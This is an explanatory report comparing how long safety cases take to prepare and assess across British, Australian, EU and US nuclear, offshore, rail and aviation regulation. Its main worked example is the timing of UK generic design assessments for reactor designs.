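# How long safety cases take to prepare and assess in nuclear, offshore, rail and aviation regulation

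## What a safety case is and who assesses it in each industry

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that wants to run the system prepares it, and in some industries a regulator must accept it before operation may begin. The method originated in Britain, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its first formal use to the nuclear industry in 1965. Offshore oil and gas companies in Britain and Australia also use it. Aircraft makers and most train builders instead seek approval by showing that they comply with written rules, which is the nearest equivalent to a safety case in those industries.

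Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks for advanced AI. AI developers release new models far more often than companies introduce new reactors or airliners, so the time a safety case takes has become a practical question for them.

### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety cases*, a guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote for its inspectors, splits a safety case into three parts. Claims are assertions that the company must show to be true with appropriate confidence. Evidence is the facts that support them, such as calculations, test results and operating experience. Arguments are the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims.

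A safety case for an offshore platform might claim that a leak from the gas compressor will not kill anyone in the living quarters. The argument could be that detectors sense the gas early, valves then cut off the supply, and the wall between the compressor and the living quarters withstands an explosion of whatever gas has already escaped. Each step needs its own evidence: response tests for the detectors, a record of how fast and how reliably the valves close, and a calculation of how large the gas cloud can grow and how hard the blast would push on the wall.

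In the method Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues describe, the argument for each hazard includes a definition of what dealing with it "adequately" would mean, followed by the evidence. Here it would mean that the wall survives the largest cloud that can form before the valves close, so the valve test matters. If the valves turn out to be slower than the designers assumed, the cloud is bigger and somebody has to redo the wall calculation. A real platform has many chains of argument like this one, and they share parts.

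"Safety case" can mean different things, which matters when measuring how long one takes to prepare or assess. The British Ministry of Defence (MOD) distinguishes the safety case, which is the whole argument and its evidence, from the safety case report that summarises it. ONR uses "safety case" both for all of a company's safety documentation and for any part of it that the company submits. A company that has "submitted its safety case" may therefore have sent in only the top-level documents from a much larger set.

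A long safety case can still be a bad one. Fourteen service personnel died when a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, and Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss severely criticised the aircraft's safety case. ONR reprints the review's list of common failings for its own inspectors. They include bureaucratic length, routine outsourcing to consultants who may never have seen the aircraft, and arguments written to show that the aircraft was safe rather than to find out how it might be unsafe. Operators at the Nimrod's home base did not know that the original safety case existed. A long preparation time is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a safety case was prepared with care.

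### The stages of the work

Companies in all four industries go through roughly the same stages: design, hazard analysis, gathering evidence, independent checking, submission, questions from the regulator, a decision, and review in service. The names differ and the stages overlap a good deal.

Regulators want to see the design early, while changes are still cheap. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the operator of a planned British production platform sends the authority a design notification before it submits the safety case, and the authority must reply with comments or state that it has none. Australia's offshore regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), runs a similar scheme. Its *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025) encourages companies to notify the regulator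 as early as they reasonably can, for example after choosing a concept but before doing much of the engineering.

Hazard analysis happens alongside design. A British offshore company must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, assess how likely and how severe each accident would be, and show that it has taken, or will take, suitable measures to control the risk. Those measures determine what evidence the company needs.

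Somebody other than the designers then has to check the work. British offshore law gives this job to a "verifier", who may not examine anything they were responsible for. The verifier examines equipment whose failure could cause a major accident and equipment meant to prevent or limit one. The company must record any reservations the verifier expresses about the scheme for these examinations. This checking starts before the platform's design is complete. In Australia the equivalent is "validation", and an operator cannot submit the safety case for a proposed facility until it has agreed the scope of validation with NOPSEMA. In rail, independent bodies check the train against technical standards. In aviation, the manufacturer's own engineers do much of the checking, under powers or approvals that the authority has given the company.

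Once a safety case is submitted, the regulator begins its formal assessment and asks questions. ONR sorts its questions about a new reactor design into queries, observations and issues, in rising order of seriousness. It checks a sample of the detail rather than reworking every calculation. In the offshore industry, the British authority can ask for further information, and the company must make any changes to the safety case that acceptance requires. The accepted safety case therefore often differs from the one first submitted.

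Operators must review the safety case periodically after it is accepted and revise it when the plant changes. NOPSEMA calls it a "living" document. Offshore, a change large enough to need fresh acceptance (a "material change") does not take effect until the regulator accepts the revised case.

A nuclear operator repeats this process several times, so any figure for how long a reactor's safety case took needs to specify which case it covers. ONR lists a preliminary case for the early design, then further cases before construction, before commissioning, for operation and for decommissioning. The early cases consist largely of claims and statements of intent, but by the operating stage the operator needs fully developed arguments and supporting evidence.

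### Goal-setting and rule compliance

In a goal-setting regime, the law sets the level of safety required, and the company chooses how to reach it and argues that it has done so. The British and Australian standard is that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In practice, the company must keep adding safety measures until the money, time or trouble needed for the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. *Australia Member Country Profile 2024* (2024), from the International Regulators' Forum (IRF), a group of offshore safety regulators, describes Australian duties as "performance based", with risks to health and safety, to the facility and to its wells all held to ALARP.

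In a rule-compliance regime the authority has written the requirements down beforehand, and the company shows that it satisfies each of them.

For the gas leak, a rule might fix the spacing of the detectors and the strength of the wall, and the company would use drawings and test certificates to show that it complied. Under ALARP, the company could instead install fewer detectors and put the living quarters on a separate platform. But it would have to persuade an assessor that this was enough, and explain why some further measure was not worth taking.

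Feakins and colleagues see flexibility and arguments fitted to the context as the point of goal-setting regulation. However, this leaves the assessor without a checklist that shows when the assessment is complete. A similar problem can arise under rule compliance when a novel design has features that no existing rule covers. The authority then has to write a new requirement before the company can show that it complies.

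No industry relies purely on prescriptive rules or purely on safety cases. Airworthiness rules for large aircraft require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, and manufacturers demonstrate this with a safety assessment much like the hazard analysis in a safety case. Railway companies that make a significant change must carry out a risk assessment and have an independent body review it. Nuclear inspectors, for their part, use established codes and good practice to help judge whether a company has reduced risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It is therefore reasonable to compare aircraft certification with a reactor safety case on how much a company must show before it may operate, but less so on what the regulator has to judge.

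### Applicants, regulators and the effect of approval

| Approval | Applicant | Assessor | Legal effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor design, Britain (generic design assessment) | The "requesting party", normally the reactor vendor | ONR, with the environmental regulators | None that binds; regulators take the result into account later |
| Nuclear site licence, Britain | The future operator | ONR | The operator may install and run a reactor on the site, subject to further permissions |
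| Offshore safety case, Britain | Operator of a production platform, or owner of a mobile rig | Health and Safety Executive, usually jointly with the Secretary of State | Operation is unlawful without acceptance |
| Offshore safety case, Australia | The registered operator | NOPSEMA | Any activity that no safety case in force provides for is unlawful |
| Vehicle authorisation, Britain | Usually the manufacturer or the body buying the trains | Office of Rail and Road | The vehicle may enter service |
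| Vehicle authorisation, EU | Usually the manufacturer | EU Agency for Railways, or a national authority if the vehicle will run in one country only | The manufacturer may place the vehicle on the market |
| Aircraft type certificate, United States | The company that designed the aircraft | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The design meets the airworthiness rules |
| Aircraft type certificate, EU | The company that designed the aircraft | European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | The design meets the airworthiness rules |

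**Nuclear.** The generic design assessment (GDA) is a voluntary review of a reactor design before it is tied to a site. If the design passes, ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation and the environmental regulators issue a Statement of Design Acceptability. According to the Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations*, the two documents mean that a station built to the design should be capable of meeting British standards. Neither document gives permission to build. ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) states that the results are not legally binding and that a company can apply for a site licence with a design that has not been through GDA.

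The site licence is the document with legal force, but it does not by itself allow nuclear safety-related construction to start. ONR can grant the licence once the company has shown that the site is suitable and that its organisation can manage nuclear safety. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) does not require a pre-construction safety report for the licence, but does require one to justify starting nuclear safety-related construction. That start is typically the first structural concrete for a building such as the one that will house the reactor. ONR controls this step through the licence conditions. The standard set has 36, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. Someone who says that a British reactor "has approval" could mean the design confirmation, the licence or the permission to start building.

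The operator also needs environmental permits and planning consent. The Environment Agency issues the permits in England, and Natural Resources Wales issues them in Wales. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* names the Scottish Environment Protection Agency as the environmental authority for Scotland.

**Offshore oil and gas.** The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assesses oil and gas installations jointly with the Secretary of State, whose officials handle the environmental aspects. Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* gives the partnership's current name as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. The Executive acts alone for carbon storage and offshore hydrogen.

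Once the authority accepts a company's safety case, the company can operate the installation, but the Safety Case Regulations 2015 require it to follow the procedures in the case that relate to health, safety or the environment. If the authority directs the company to revise the case and does not accept the revision, it can suspend the case, and the installation must then stop operating.

NOPSEMA covers both safety and the environment by itself. Australian law makes it an offence to carry out an activity at an offshore facility without a safety case in force that provides for it, and prosecutors do not have to prove intent. One project can need several cases, because a new platform needs one and so does a construction barge helping to install it. Tugs and supply vessels do not need one. NOPSEMA can also withdraw its acceptance of a case, for instance if the operator fails to revise it when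 required.

**Rail.** Britain had formal railway safety cases from 1994 until regulations of 2006 replaced them. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train collision, wrote that safety case regimes should "encourage people to think as actively as they can ...", a line that ONR still quotes to its nuclear inspectors. Today the Office of Rail and Road, the safety and economic regulator for British railways, approves vehicles and companies separately. For a new train, independent bodies certify compliance with the technical standards, and the regulator reviews the resulting file more than the train. A company that runs trains needs a safety certificate, and one that manages track needs a safety authorisation. Both rest on the company's safety management system, so they resemble a safety case more closely than the vehicle approval does.

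The EU's process is similar, but authorisation only lets the manufacturer put the vehicle on the market. The train operator must still check that the vehicle suits the route.

**Aviation.** The FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* sets out five phases that begin with an application and may end with a type certificate, the finding that a design meets the airworthiness rules. Engines and propellers need their own type certificates, so a new airliner with a new engine involves at least two certification projects.

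A type certificate covers the design only. The manufacturer needs a separate approval for its production line, each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, and the airline needs permission to operate. EASA is the EU's counterpart to the FAA. An aircraft maker that wants to sell in both markets needs a type certificate from each, and the authority that certifies second relies heavily on the first one's work.

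## Deciding what to count: start dates, end dates and legal time limits

A quoted duration depends on which event starts the count, which event ends it, whether waiting time counts, and whether the unit is calendar time or hours of work. These choices usually go unstated, and regulators and companies make them differently, sometimes for the same project.

A count can start when the company begins work on its safety case, when it first sends something to the regulator, or when the regulator agrees that the application is complete. Regulators often use the completeness date. For example, *Starting Mainline Rail Operations* (2024), from the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), allows four weeks for authorising a vehicle from receipt of the complete application and expressly excludes the time needed to prepare it. Offshore, receipt of a submission does not always start the count. NOPSEMA first checks,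 for example, whether the company has agreed the scope of validation, and a failed check can delay the start of the assessment or lead NOPSEMA to return the submission. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can also return a case after an initial review, according to its *Competent Authority Portal ('CAP') Industry User Guidance for Safety Cases* (2025). If the company then resubmits and the count starts from the second submission, it omits the time spent on the first.

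The count might end with the regulator's first reply, its acceptance of the case, or permission to operate. Acceptance can be partial, since NOPSEMA may accept a case for one stage of a facility's life and reject the rest.

Waiting time matters most where the legal time limit pauses while the regulator waits for information. Under Australia's *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024*, NOPSEMA has 90 days to comment on the design notification for a new production facility, not counting the days between its request for more information and the arrival of the last answer. If it asks on day 40 and the company takes 50 days to reply, NOPSEMA can comment as late as around day 140 and still meet the limit.

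Hours of work are a separate measure from calendar time. A regulator that puts twice as many people on a case may finish it sooner but spend more hours on it.

### Notice periods, deadlines, targets and measured times

"Six months" might be a notice period, a decision deadline, a service target or a measured elapsed time.

A notice period binds the company. Under Britain's Safety Case Regulations 2015, the operator of a production platform must submit its safety case at least six months before operation begins, and the owner of a mobile rig must submit one three months before moving the rig in British waters to operate there. The authority can shorten either period. Even if the operator submits on time, a platform cannot start up until the authority accepts the case. The notice period is therefore the shortest normal gap between submission and operation, and it does not show how long assessment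 takes, which could be four months or nine.

HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) builds a working timetable around these periods, scheduling the decision for days 176 to 180 for a production platform and days 86 to 90 for a mobile rig or a material change. The six months are a legal duty for the operator but a service target for HSE, which can propose a later date if the work is running late. The company has to agree to the new date.

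A decision deadline applies to the regulator, but it is often less strict than it appears. NOPSEMA has 90 days to respond to a new safety case and 30 days to respond to a revised one. It can meet either deadline by writing to say that it cannot decide yet and proposing a timetable. If it misses the deadline, its eventual decision is still valid. When a company changes and resubmits a case that NOPSEMA proposed to reject, a new period begins. The provisions on new safety cases have no clock stop, unlike those on design notifications. NOPSEMA must give the company at least 30 days to answer a request for information, so one round of questions can use up a third of the 90 days.

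*Processing the Application*, a chapter of the EU's rules on authorising rail vehicles, gives the authorising body one month from receipt to check that the file is complete, then four months from its acknowledgement of completeness to decide. A manufacturer should therefore allow five months rather than four, and more if the file has gaps.

In a deadline, then, a planner has the date by which to expect a reply. Approval may come later, or never.

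Service targets have no legal force. ORR's *Interoperability* states that ORR has no mandatory time limit for authorising a vehicle or a piece of infrastructure, but tells applicants to allow four weeks. Giles Turner, ORR's head of interoperability, said in the ORR podcast *Authorisations* that ORR set this target itself and should meet it when an application is complete. If an application is faulty, ORR tries to help the applicant fix it, and "the four weeks go very fast". ORR's *Investing in the rail network* warns that an applicant must correct any shortcomings and resubmit for a further assessment, so the four weeks can repeat. The target is a fair guide to how long ORR needs for a good application, but a poor one to the length of the whole project, because Turner wants applicants to be thinking about exemptions from technical standards two years before they apply.

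Only measured elapsed time shows how long a case actually took, including queues, slow answers and corrections. It is therefore the best basis for an estimate if there are enough similar cases. A single case cannot show how much of the time was necessary.

### The UK ABWR: one reactor, four durations

The UK ABWR is the British version of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design already running in Japan. Hitachi-GE put it through generic design assessment (GDA), and Horizon Nuclear Power planned to build the first one at Wylfa Newydd in Wales. ONR's timeline has several possible starting points and ends with the Design Acceptance Confirmation in December 2017.

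| Start of the count | Date | Months to acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy minister asks the regulators to assess the design | January 2013 | 59 |
| Step 1, preparation, begins | April 2013 | 56 |
| Step 2, initial assessment, begins | January 2014 | 47 |
| Step 4, detailed assessment of the evidence, begins | November 2015 | 25 |

The timeline gives only months, so each figure could be out by a month. Sources also differ slightly on the steps in between. ONR's timeline starts Step 3 in August 2014, while World Nuclear News' *Hitachi-GE's UK reactor enters final assessment stage* describes a Step 3 report that covers the period from September.

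The company and the regulator counted from different start dates when they announced the result, and both counts are correct. Hitachi's *UK ABWR successfully completes GDA process* (2017) counts from April 2013 and reports that the design completed the assessment within a five-year target. In ONR's *Summary of the GDA Assessment of Hitachi-GE Nuclear Energy, Ltd.'s UK ABWR* (2017), the chief nuclear inspector writes of "four years of regulatory scrutiny", which fits a count from Step 2, when the main technical discussions began.

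For a company planning its own GDA, 56 months is the most useful of the four figures because it covers the whole formal process. The 47-month figure is a better measure of technical assessment. The 59-month figure includes three months between a minister's request and the start of the process, which have little to do with safety work. The 25-month figure makes the process look quicker than it was, because it starts at Step 4 in November 2015. ONR had by then examined the main claims in Step 2 and the arguments in Step 3, and a company could not have skipped those steps.

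The end date needs a label too. ONR's *Design Acceptance Confirmation* for the reactor is not permission to build, so none of these four figures measures how long it takes to get a reactor approved for construction.

NS Energy reported early in the assessment that the regulators planned to finish in December 2017, provided that Hitachi-GE's submissions were acceptable and on time, and they did finish that month. The elapsed time therefore reflects the regulators' schedule as well as the amount of work, and the dates alone cannot show whether a shorter schedule would have succeeded.

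ONR spent just over 20,000 inspector days on the project, plus more than £9.5 million on outside experts, and Hitachi-GE had to commit about £34 million to cover ONR's costs. At 220 working days a year, 20,000 days is about 91 years of one inspector's work, or roughly 23 inspectors working full time over the 47 months from Step 2. Hitachi reports that the applicant's team peaked at well over 300 people from three companies. A regulator with only ten inspectors available could have taken more than twice as long to do the same work.

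### Adding up the total time

None of the figures for the UK ABWR includes all of the preparation. A simple formula for the whole job is:

Total time = preparation + assessment + rework − overlap

Preparation runs from the start of work on the case until the company has submitted all of it. Assessment runs from the first submission to the regulator's first decision. Rework is the time the company takes to correct a case that the regulator would not accept, plus the time the regulator takes to reassess it. Overlap is any time that the other three terms count more than once, so a month in which all three activities run is subtracted twice. The formula leaves out periods when nobody is working on the case, so these have to be added as an extra term.

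In this invented example, a company spends 18 months preparing a safety case but sends the regulator the first part after 14 months. The regulator reaches its first decision 12 months later, in month 26, and declines to accept the case. The company expected this and began its corrections in month 24. The corrections and the second assessment together take 5 months. Preparation overlaps with the first assessment by 4 months, and the first assessment overlaps with the corrections by 2, so the total is 18 + 12 + 5 − 6 = 29 months.

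The same invented project could also be accurately reported as taking 12 months from first submission to first decision, 15 months from first submission to acceptance, or 11 months from the last part's submission to acceptance. Adding the three stages together would overstate the total, at 35 months.

Preparation and assessment can overlap heavily. Hitachi-GE submitted more than 6,000 technical documents during the UK ABWR assessment, and its description of the reference design stayed open to controlled changes until the end. Much of the rework also took place during the assessment. ONR raised its two most serious issues in 2015 and closed them in 2016 and 2017, before it made its decision, so adding that time to the assessment's 56 months would count it twice.

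Preparation time is harder to measure. Development of the ABWR began in 1978, and the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the design from 1987 to 1997, by which time two units were in commercial operation in Japan. Hitachi-GE could not have made its British safety case without the engineering and evidence from this earlier work. An applicant whose reactor has never been built should expect to spend longer preparing than one whose design is already in operation, even if the assessments take equally long.

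### How a baseline goes wrong

A baseline drawn from many cases can mislead even when every date in it is correct.

A list of accepted safety cases leaves out withdrawn ones, which makes the process look quicker and more certain than it was. HSE's guidance lets a company withdraw a safety case partway through, normally after talking to the inspector, and processing then stops. Some of these cases might otherwise have ended in refusal or a long argument. If there are more submissions than decisions and pending cases combined, that is a sign that withdrawals have been left out. Unfinished cases distort recent years in a similar way, because the slow ones are not on the list yet. If average durations drop sharply in the last year or two of a dataset, unfinished cases are the first thing to check.

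Pauses, by contrast, lengthen the measured time, because the calendar keeps running when a company stops work for lack of a customer or money. For the AP1000, a reactor made by the American company Westinghouse, ONR granted interim acceptance in December 2011 with 51 issues open, and the process restarted only in 2014. A count from the first step to final acceptance therefore includes at least two years of standstill. Such a pause appears as a long stretch without submissions, questions or meetings, followed by an announcement that work has resumed. It is best to give the duration both with and without the pause, since a company's investors have to wait through the pause too.

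Averaging new designs together with small changes can give a misleading figure, because changes are much more common. NOPSEMA's *Annual Data Tables* (2025) list 135 new safety cases and 738 revisions on which the regulator gave formal notice between 2016 and September 2025. If each had taken exactly its legal period, 90 days for a new case and 30 for a revision, the average would be about 39 days, less than half the time for a new case, and the median would be 30. An average close to the usual time for a small change probably has this problem, which can be fixed by averaging the two groups separately.

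A regulator can reply on time without approving anything. NOPSEMA's *Quarterly Data Tables* record 97% of first notifications on safety cases as on time in the first quarter of 2025, but only 74% of the assessments completed that quarter ended in acceptance. A first notification can be a letter saying that NOPSEMA needs more time. A punctuality rate is therefore of little use for estimating time to approval unless the dates of acceptance are also given.

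## Assessing a reactor design in Britain

Four reactor designs have completed a full generic design assessment (GDA) in Britain. The quickest took 56 months and the slowest about ten years, including a long pause. In 2026 the regulators said they want to assess future designs within two years, but that target covers less of the process than the earlier times do.

GDA grew out of the government's 2006 Energy Review. ONR says the idea was that a standard design with a well-developed safety case would take less time to assess and leave a future operator with less uncertainty. The first round began in 2007 with four designs.

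### What happens in each step

GDA originally had four steps, which the UK ABWR went through: preparation, then claims, arguments and detailed evidence. According to ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* (2024), GDA changed to three steps in 2019 because of lessons from earlier assessments.

Some work comes before Step 1. The government has to ask the regulators to assess the design, and the company has to agree to pay ONR's costs. ONR considers the time for this largely outside its control and gives indicative timescales only for what follows:

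| Step | What happens | Possible result | Indicative months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Initiation | The company and the regulators agree the scope and timetable, and the company identifies where it falls short of British expectations | Agreement to start Step 2 | 12 |
| 2. Fundamental assessment | Inspectors look for any problem serious enough to rule the design out | A "GDA statement" of the regulator's position | 12 |
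| 3. Detailed assessment | Inspectors examine a sample of the detailed safety and security evidence | Design Acceptance Confirmation, an interim version of it, or neither | 24 |

A full assessment typically covers 22 technical topics, from chemistry and civil engineering to human factors and security.

The Rolls-Royce SMR, a 470-megawatt small modular reactor, was the first design to enter the three-step process. At the start of Step 2, the company submitted the first version of its top-level chapters, which cover environment, safety, security and safeguards (the accounting that keeps nuclear material out of weapons). It submitted more detailed documents during the step, on an agreed schedule. In December 2023, eight months into the step, the company froze the design at a "design reference point", after which any change had to go through a formal procedure. At the end of the step, it submitted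 a second version of the chapters that matched the frozen design.

Over the 16 months of Step 2, ONR held more than 250 meetings and other exchanges with the company and sampled more than 900 submissions. It raised no issues of the most serious kind. It raised two observations, one about how the company was developing its case and one about its probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how likely various combinations of failures are.

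ONR was satisfied with the company's approach to reducing risks to as low as reasonably practicable. It could not yet judge whether the design achieved this, because neither the design nor the safety case was mature enough. ONR makes that judgement in Step 3, for which the company agreed to submit more than 1,000 documents and expected to write at least two more versions of the case. Step 3 involves fewer documents per month than Step 2 did, but inspectors have to examine them in much more depth.

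A company can ask for a two-step assessment and stop with a GDA statement instead of going on to Step 3, for example because its design is still a concept. ONR will not assess every part of a design on its own. For example, it would turn away a company that wanted an opinion on only a new control system, because inspectors could not judge the system without knowing the plant around it. ONR also wants designs to be mature enough that its inspectors do not end up helping to design the reactor.

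### What the final confirmation permits

The Design Acceptance Confirmation does not give permission to build. Natural Resources Wales' *Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor design completes second step of regulatory assessment* states that it does not guarantee a site licence or environmental permits either. It is useful in practice because the operator can reuse the evidence. ONR and the environmental regulators explain in a joint statement that a site licence requires roughly the confidence in the design that Step 2 provides, while starting nuclear safety-related construction requires information equivalent to Step 3. An operator that buys a fully assessed design already has most of that information.

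The design assessment covers nothing specific to the site. For the Rolls-Royce reactor, it assumes a generic British site rather than Wylfa, on Anglesey, where the first of these reactors will be built (ONR, 2026).

New reactor technology also needs "justification", a separate government decision that its benefits outweigh the possible harm to health from radiation. *UK Government Grants Nuclear Justification For Rolls-Royce SMR Design* (Kraev, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Industry Association applied for this in July 2024 and that the government approved it in March 2026, about 20 months later. The process ran alongside Step 3, so it added no time to the total. It could cause a considerable delay for a design that finished GDA in two years if the company applied late.

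### Recorded durations

The table lists every design that has finished GDA, withdrawn from it, or reached Step 3. All figures are elapsed months. ONR gives only the start year for the first round, so those totals are ranges.

| Design and applicant | Start | End | Months in each step | Total months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK EPR (EDF and AREVA) | 2007 | December 2012 | No step dates | 60–71 |
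| AP1000 (Westinghouse) | 2007 | March 2017 | No step dates | 111–122, including a pause |
| Two other first-round designs | 2007 | Applicants withdrew | – | – |
| UK ABWR (Hitachi-GE) | April 2013 | December 2017 | 9, 7, 15, 25 | 56 |
| UK HPR1000 (General Nuclear System) | January 2017 | February 2022 | 10, 12, 15, 24 | 61 |
| Rolls-Royce SMR | April 2022 | In Step 3 | 12, 16, then 29 planned | 57 planned |
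| SMR-300 (Holtec), two steps only | October 2023* | March 2026 | 10, 19 | 29 |
| BWRX-300 (GE Vernova Hitachi), two steps only | January 2024* | December 2025 | 11, 12 | 23 |

*Date of the government's request, so the figure for Step 1 includes any wait before the step began.

ONR's *Assessment of reactors* gives the completion dates for the older designs, and ONR's page on the UK HPR1000 gives the step dates for that reactor. The final step took about two years for both the UK HPR1000 and the UK ABWR, or 39% and 45% of their total assessment times respectively.

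The pause explains only part of the AP1000's long total. Interim acceptance came 48 to 59 months after the start, in line with the other designs, but Westinghouse needed another 27 to 38 months to close the open issues after work restarted in 2014. ONR now expects a separate period for resolving issues only in exceptional cases.

Two of the six designs that entered assessment before the Rolls-Royce SMR never finished. If a company uses the four completed assessments to estimate how long its own will take, it leaves out a third of the early applicants.

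Assessments have taken longer than ONR's indicative times, which add up to 48 months for the three steps. The UK ABWR took eight months longer and the UK HPR1000 took 13 months longer, although both went through the older four-step version. The UK ABWR did finish on the date the regulators had planned. The 48 months are closer to a best case than an average, because they assume that the company meets all of ONR's requirements, has suitable documents ready at the start of each step and submits nothing late. No design has yet completed all three steps of the current process, so the 48 months cannot be checked directly.

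The UK ABWR's assessment cost £34 million in fees and took 20,000 inspector days. Comparable totals are harder to find for the other designs, and the Rolls-Royce SMR won't have a final total until its assessment ends. The fees are probably a small part of what an applicant spends. Kraev puts the funding for developing the Rolls-Royce design at £210 million from the government and £280 million from private investors.

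### The Rolls-Royce SMR's completion date

At the end of Step 1, ONR planned for the whole assessment to take 53 months and end in August 2026. By the end of Step 2, in July 2024, ONR had extended this to 57 months, ending in December 2026. Kraev still gave the August date in March 2026. *New nuclear at Wylfa*, by Senedd Research, the Welsh Parliament's research service, gives the December date.

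August has passed, and a decision by December 2026 looks unattainable. In July 2026 the Environment Agency's *Regulating modular nuclear reactors* (2026) said the design was still in Step 3 and a public consultation was due to start in February 2027. The Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Rolls-Royce SMR* (2024) says the agency considers the responses before it decides. ONR could in principle issue its confirmation sooner, but the two regulators issued theirs together for the UK HPR1000.

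ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) also indicates a later finish. ONR expects Step 3 to continue "throughout the next year", and its next financial year ends in March 2027. On that basis, the assessment will take at least 60 months, compared with 53 in the first plan and 57 in the second. Neither regulator gave a new completion date or a reason for the change in these documents, and ONR's report presents the continuation as something ONR had anticipated.

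Early evidence from the Rolls-Royce SMR suggests that the change from four steps to three has shortened the middle of the assessment but lengthened the end. The new Step 2, which covers roughly the same ground as the old Steps 2 and 3, took 16 months. The old steps took 22 months for the UK ABWR and 27 for the UK HPR1000. But the last step will take at least 32 months for the Rolls-Royce SMR, compared with 25 and 24 for the other two. Counted from the start of Step 2, its technical assessment will have lasted at least 48 months, compared with 47 for the UK ABWR and 51 for the UK HPR1000.

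This is a single case, and Rolls-Royce's design was less settled than the ABWR, which was already running in Japan. Rolls-Royce began design work in 2015, seven years before Step 1, and was still developing the design during the assessment. A vendor with a finished design might benefit more from the three-step process.

Rolls-Royce SMR signed a contract in April 2026, before the result of the assessment, to supply the reactors on Anglesey to Great British Energy – Nuclear, the government's nuclear company. A late confirmation therefore delays the project only if a later step depends on it.

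### Two-step assessments of the BWRX-300 and the SMR-300

The BWRX-300 and the SMR-300, both small reactors, went through Steps 1 and 2 only. Step 2 took 12 months for the BWRX-300, which matches the indicative time, and 19 months for the SMR-300.

Help from other regulators may account for part of the gap. ONR's *International Collaboration on New Reactor Designs* (2026) reports that the American and Canadian nuclear regulators were assessing the BWRX-300 at the same time and shared their evaluations. For instance, the two had jointly reviewed its advanced construction techniques, and the Canadians had examined the reliability of its shutdown systems in detail. ONR says this significantly benefited its own assessment. ONR had much less to draw on for the SMR-300, because it was the first regulator to reach a formal judgement on that design.

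Another possible explanation is that Holtec had recently changed its design and so probably had less documentation ready. The government originally asked for an assessment of a 160-megawatt reactor, and Holtec raised the output to 300 megawatts before the process began. Because there are only two cases and they differ in at least two ways, nobody can say how many of the seven months came from foreign reviews.

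The change of design also makes the start date uncertain. ONR says the government made its request in June 2023, when the reactor was still the smaller version, but ONR's list of assessments gives the start date as October 2023. Counting from June would raise the total from 29 months to 33.

These two designs skipped the longest step, so comparing either total with the 56 or 61 months of a full assessment does not show that small reactors are quicker to assess. The Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Holtec International SMR-300* found no fundamental environmental shortfalls, but noted that a later detailed assessment could still identify further concerns. Whoever builds an SMR-300 will have to supply the detailed evidence for that assessment, either in an extended GDA or during licensing and permitting for a particular site.

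That may not happen soon in Britain for the BWRX-300. Great British Energy – Nuclear did not choose it for its first project, and ONR is no longer working on the design to support any British project.

### Waiting to enter

Every total in the table leaves out some or all of the time between a company's first approach to the regulators and the start of Step 1.

TerraPower, an American company, began early discussions with ONR about its sodium-cooled Natrium reactor in November 2024. It held technical workshops with the regulators from May to August 2025, applied to the government in October 2025 and received a favourable decision in February 2026. World Nuclear News' *TerraPower's Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process* (2026) reported that the assessment formally started in June 2026. That was 19 months after the early discussions began and eight months after the application.

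X-energy, another American company, started talking to ONR in March 2025 about its gas-cooled Xe-100. According to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026), the company applied in June 2026 and the government told the regulators to go ahead in September. The assessment still had no start date then, because ONR and X-energy first had to settle timescales and resources.

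Other requests have not yet led to an assessment. The government asked ONR in August 2024 to assess Westinghouse's AP300, but Westinghouse had yet to confirm a start date, according to ONR's annual report published in July 2026. The reactor developer Newcleo gave up its British programme in July 2025, the month after the government requested an assessment of its design.

These waits are mostly commercial, so it would be unfair to count them as regulatory delay. They are still useful, because some of the discussions cover the same questions as Step 1. A company planning a project should allow for them separately, and judging by Natrium, a year and a half is a reasonable first guess.

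### The two-year aim

The two-year figure comes from an agreement that ONR and the American regulator signed in September 2025. According to ONR, they agreed to aim for reactor design reviews within two years and site licensing within one, partly by relying on each other's assessments. There was also political pressure in Britain for faster reviews. A government taskforce called for a "radical reset" of nuclear regulation in November 2025 and made 47 recommendations. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that the government wants the resulting reforms finished by the end of 2027.

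In June 2026 the regulators set out their approach in a joint statement published by ONR. They said they were "working towards" completing assessments within two years, which makes two years a service target. They warned that late or poor documents, or significant design changes, would make an assessment longer.

Two changes affect how to interpret the two-year figure. Initiation becomes a separate activity that is not counted in the two years, and a company has to meet stricter entry criteria before Step 2 or Step 3 can begin. The next table shows how much of the reduction comes from excluding initiation.

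| Basis | Whole process, months | Without Step 1 | Further cut needed to reach 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ONR's indicative timescales | 48 | 36 | 12 |
| UK ABWR | 56 | 47 | 23 |
| UK HPR1000 | 61 | 51 | 27 |
| Rolls-Royce SMR, plan of July 2024 | 57 | 45 | 21 |

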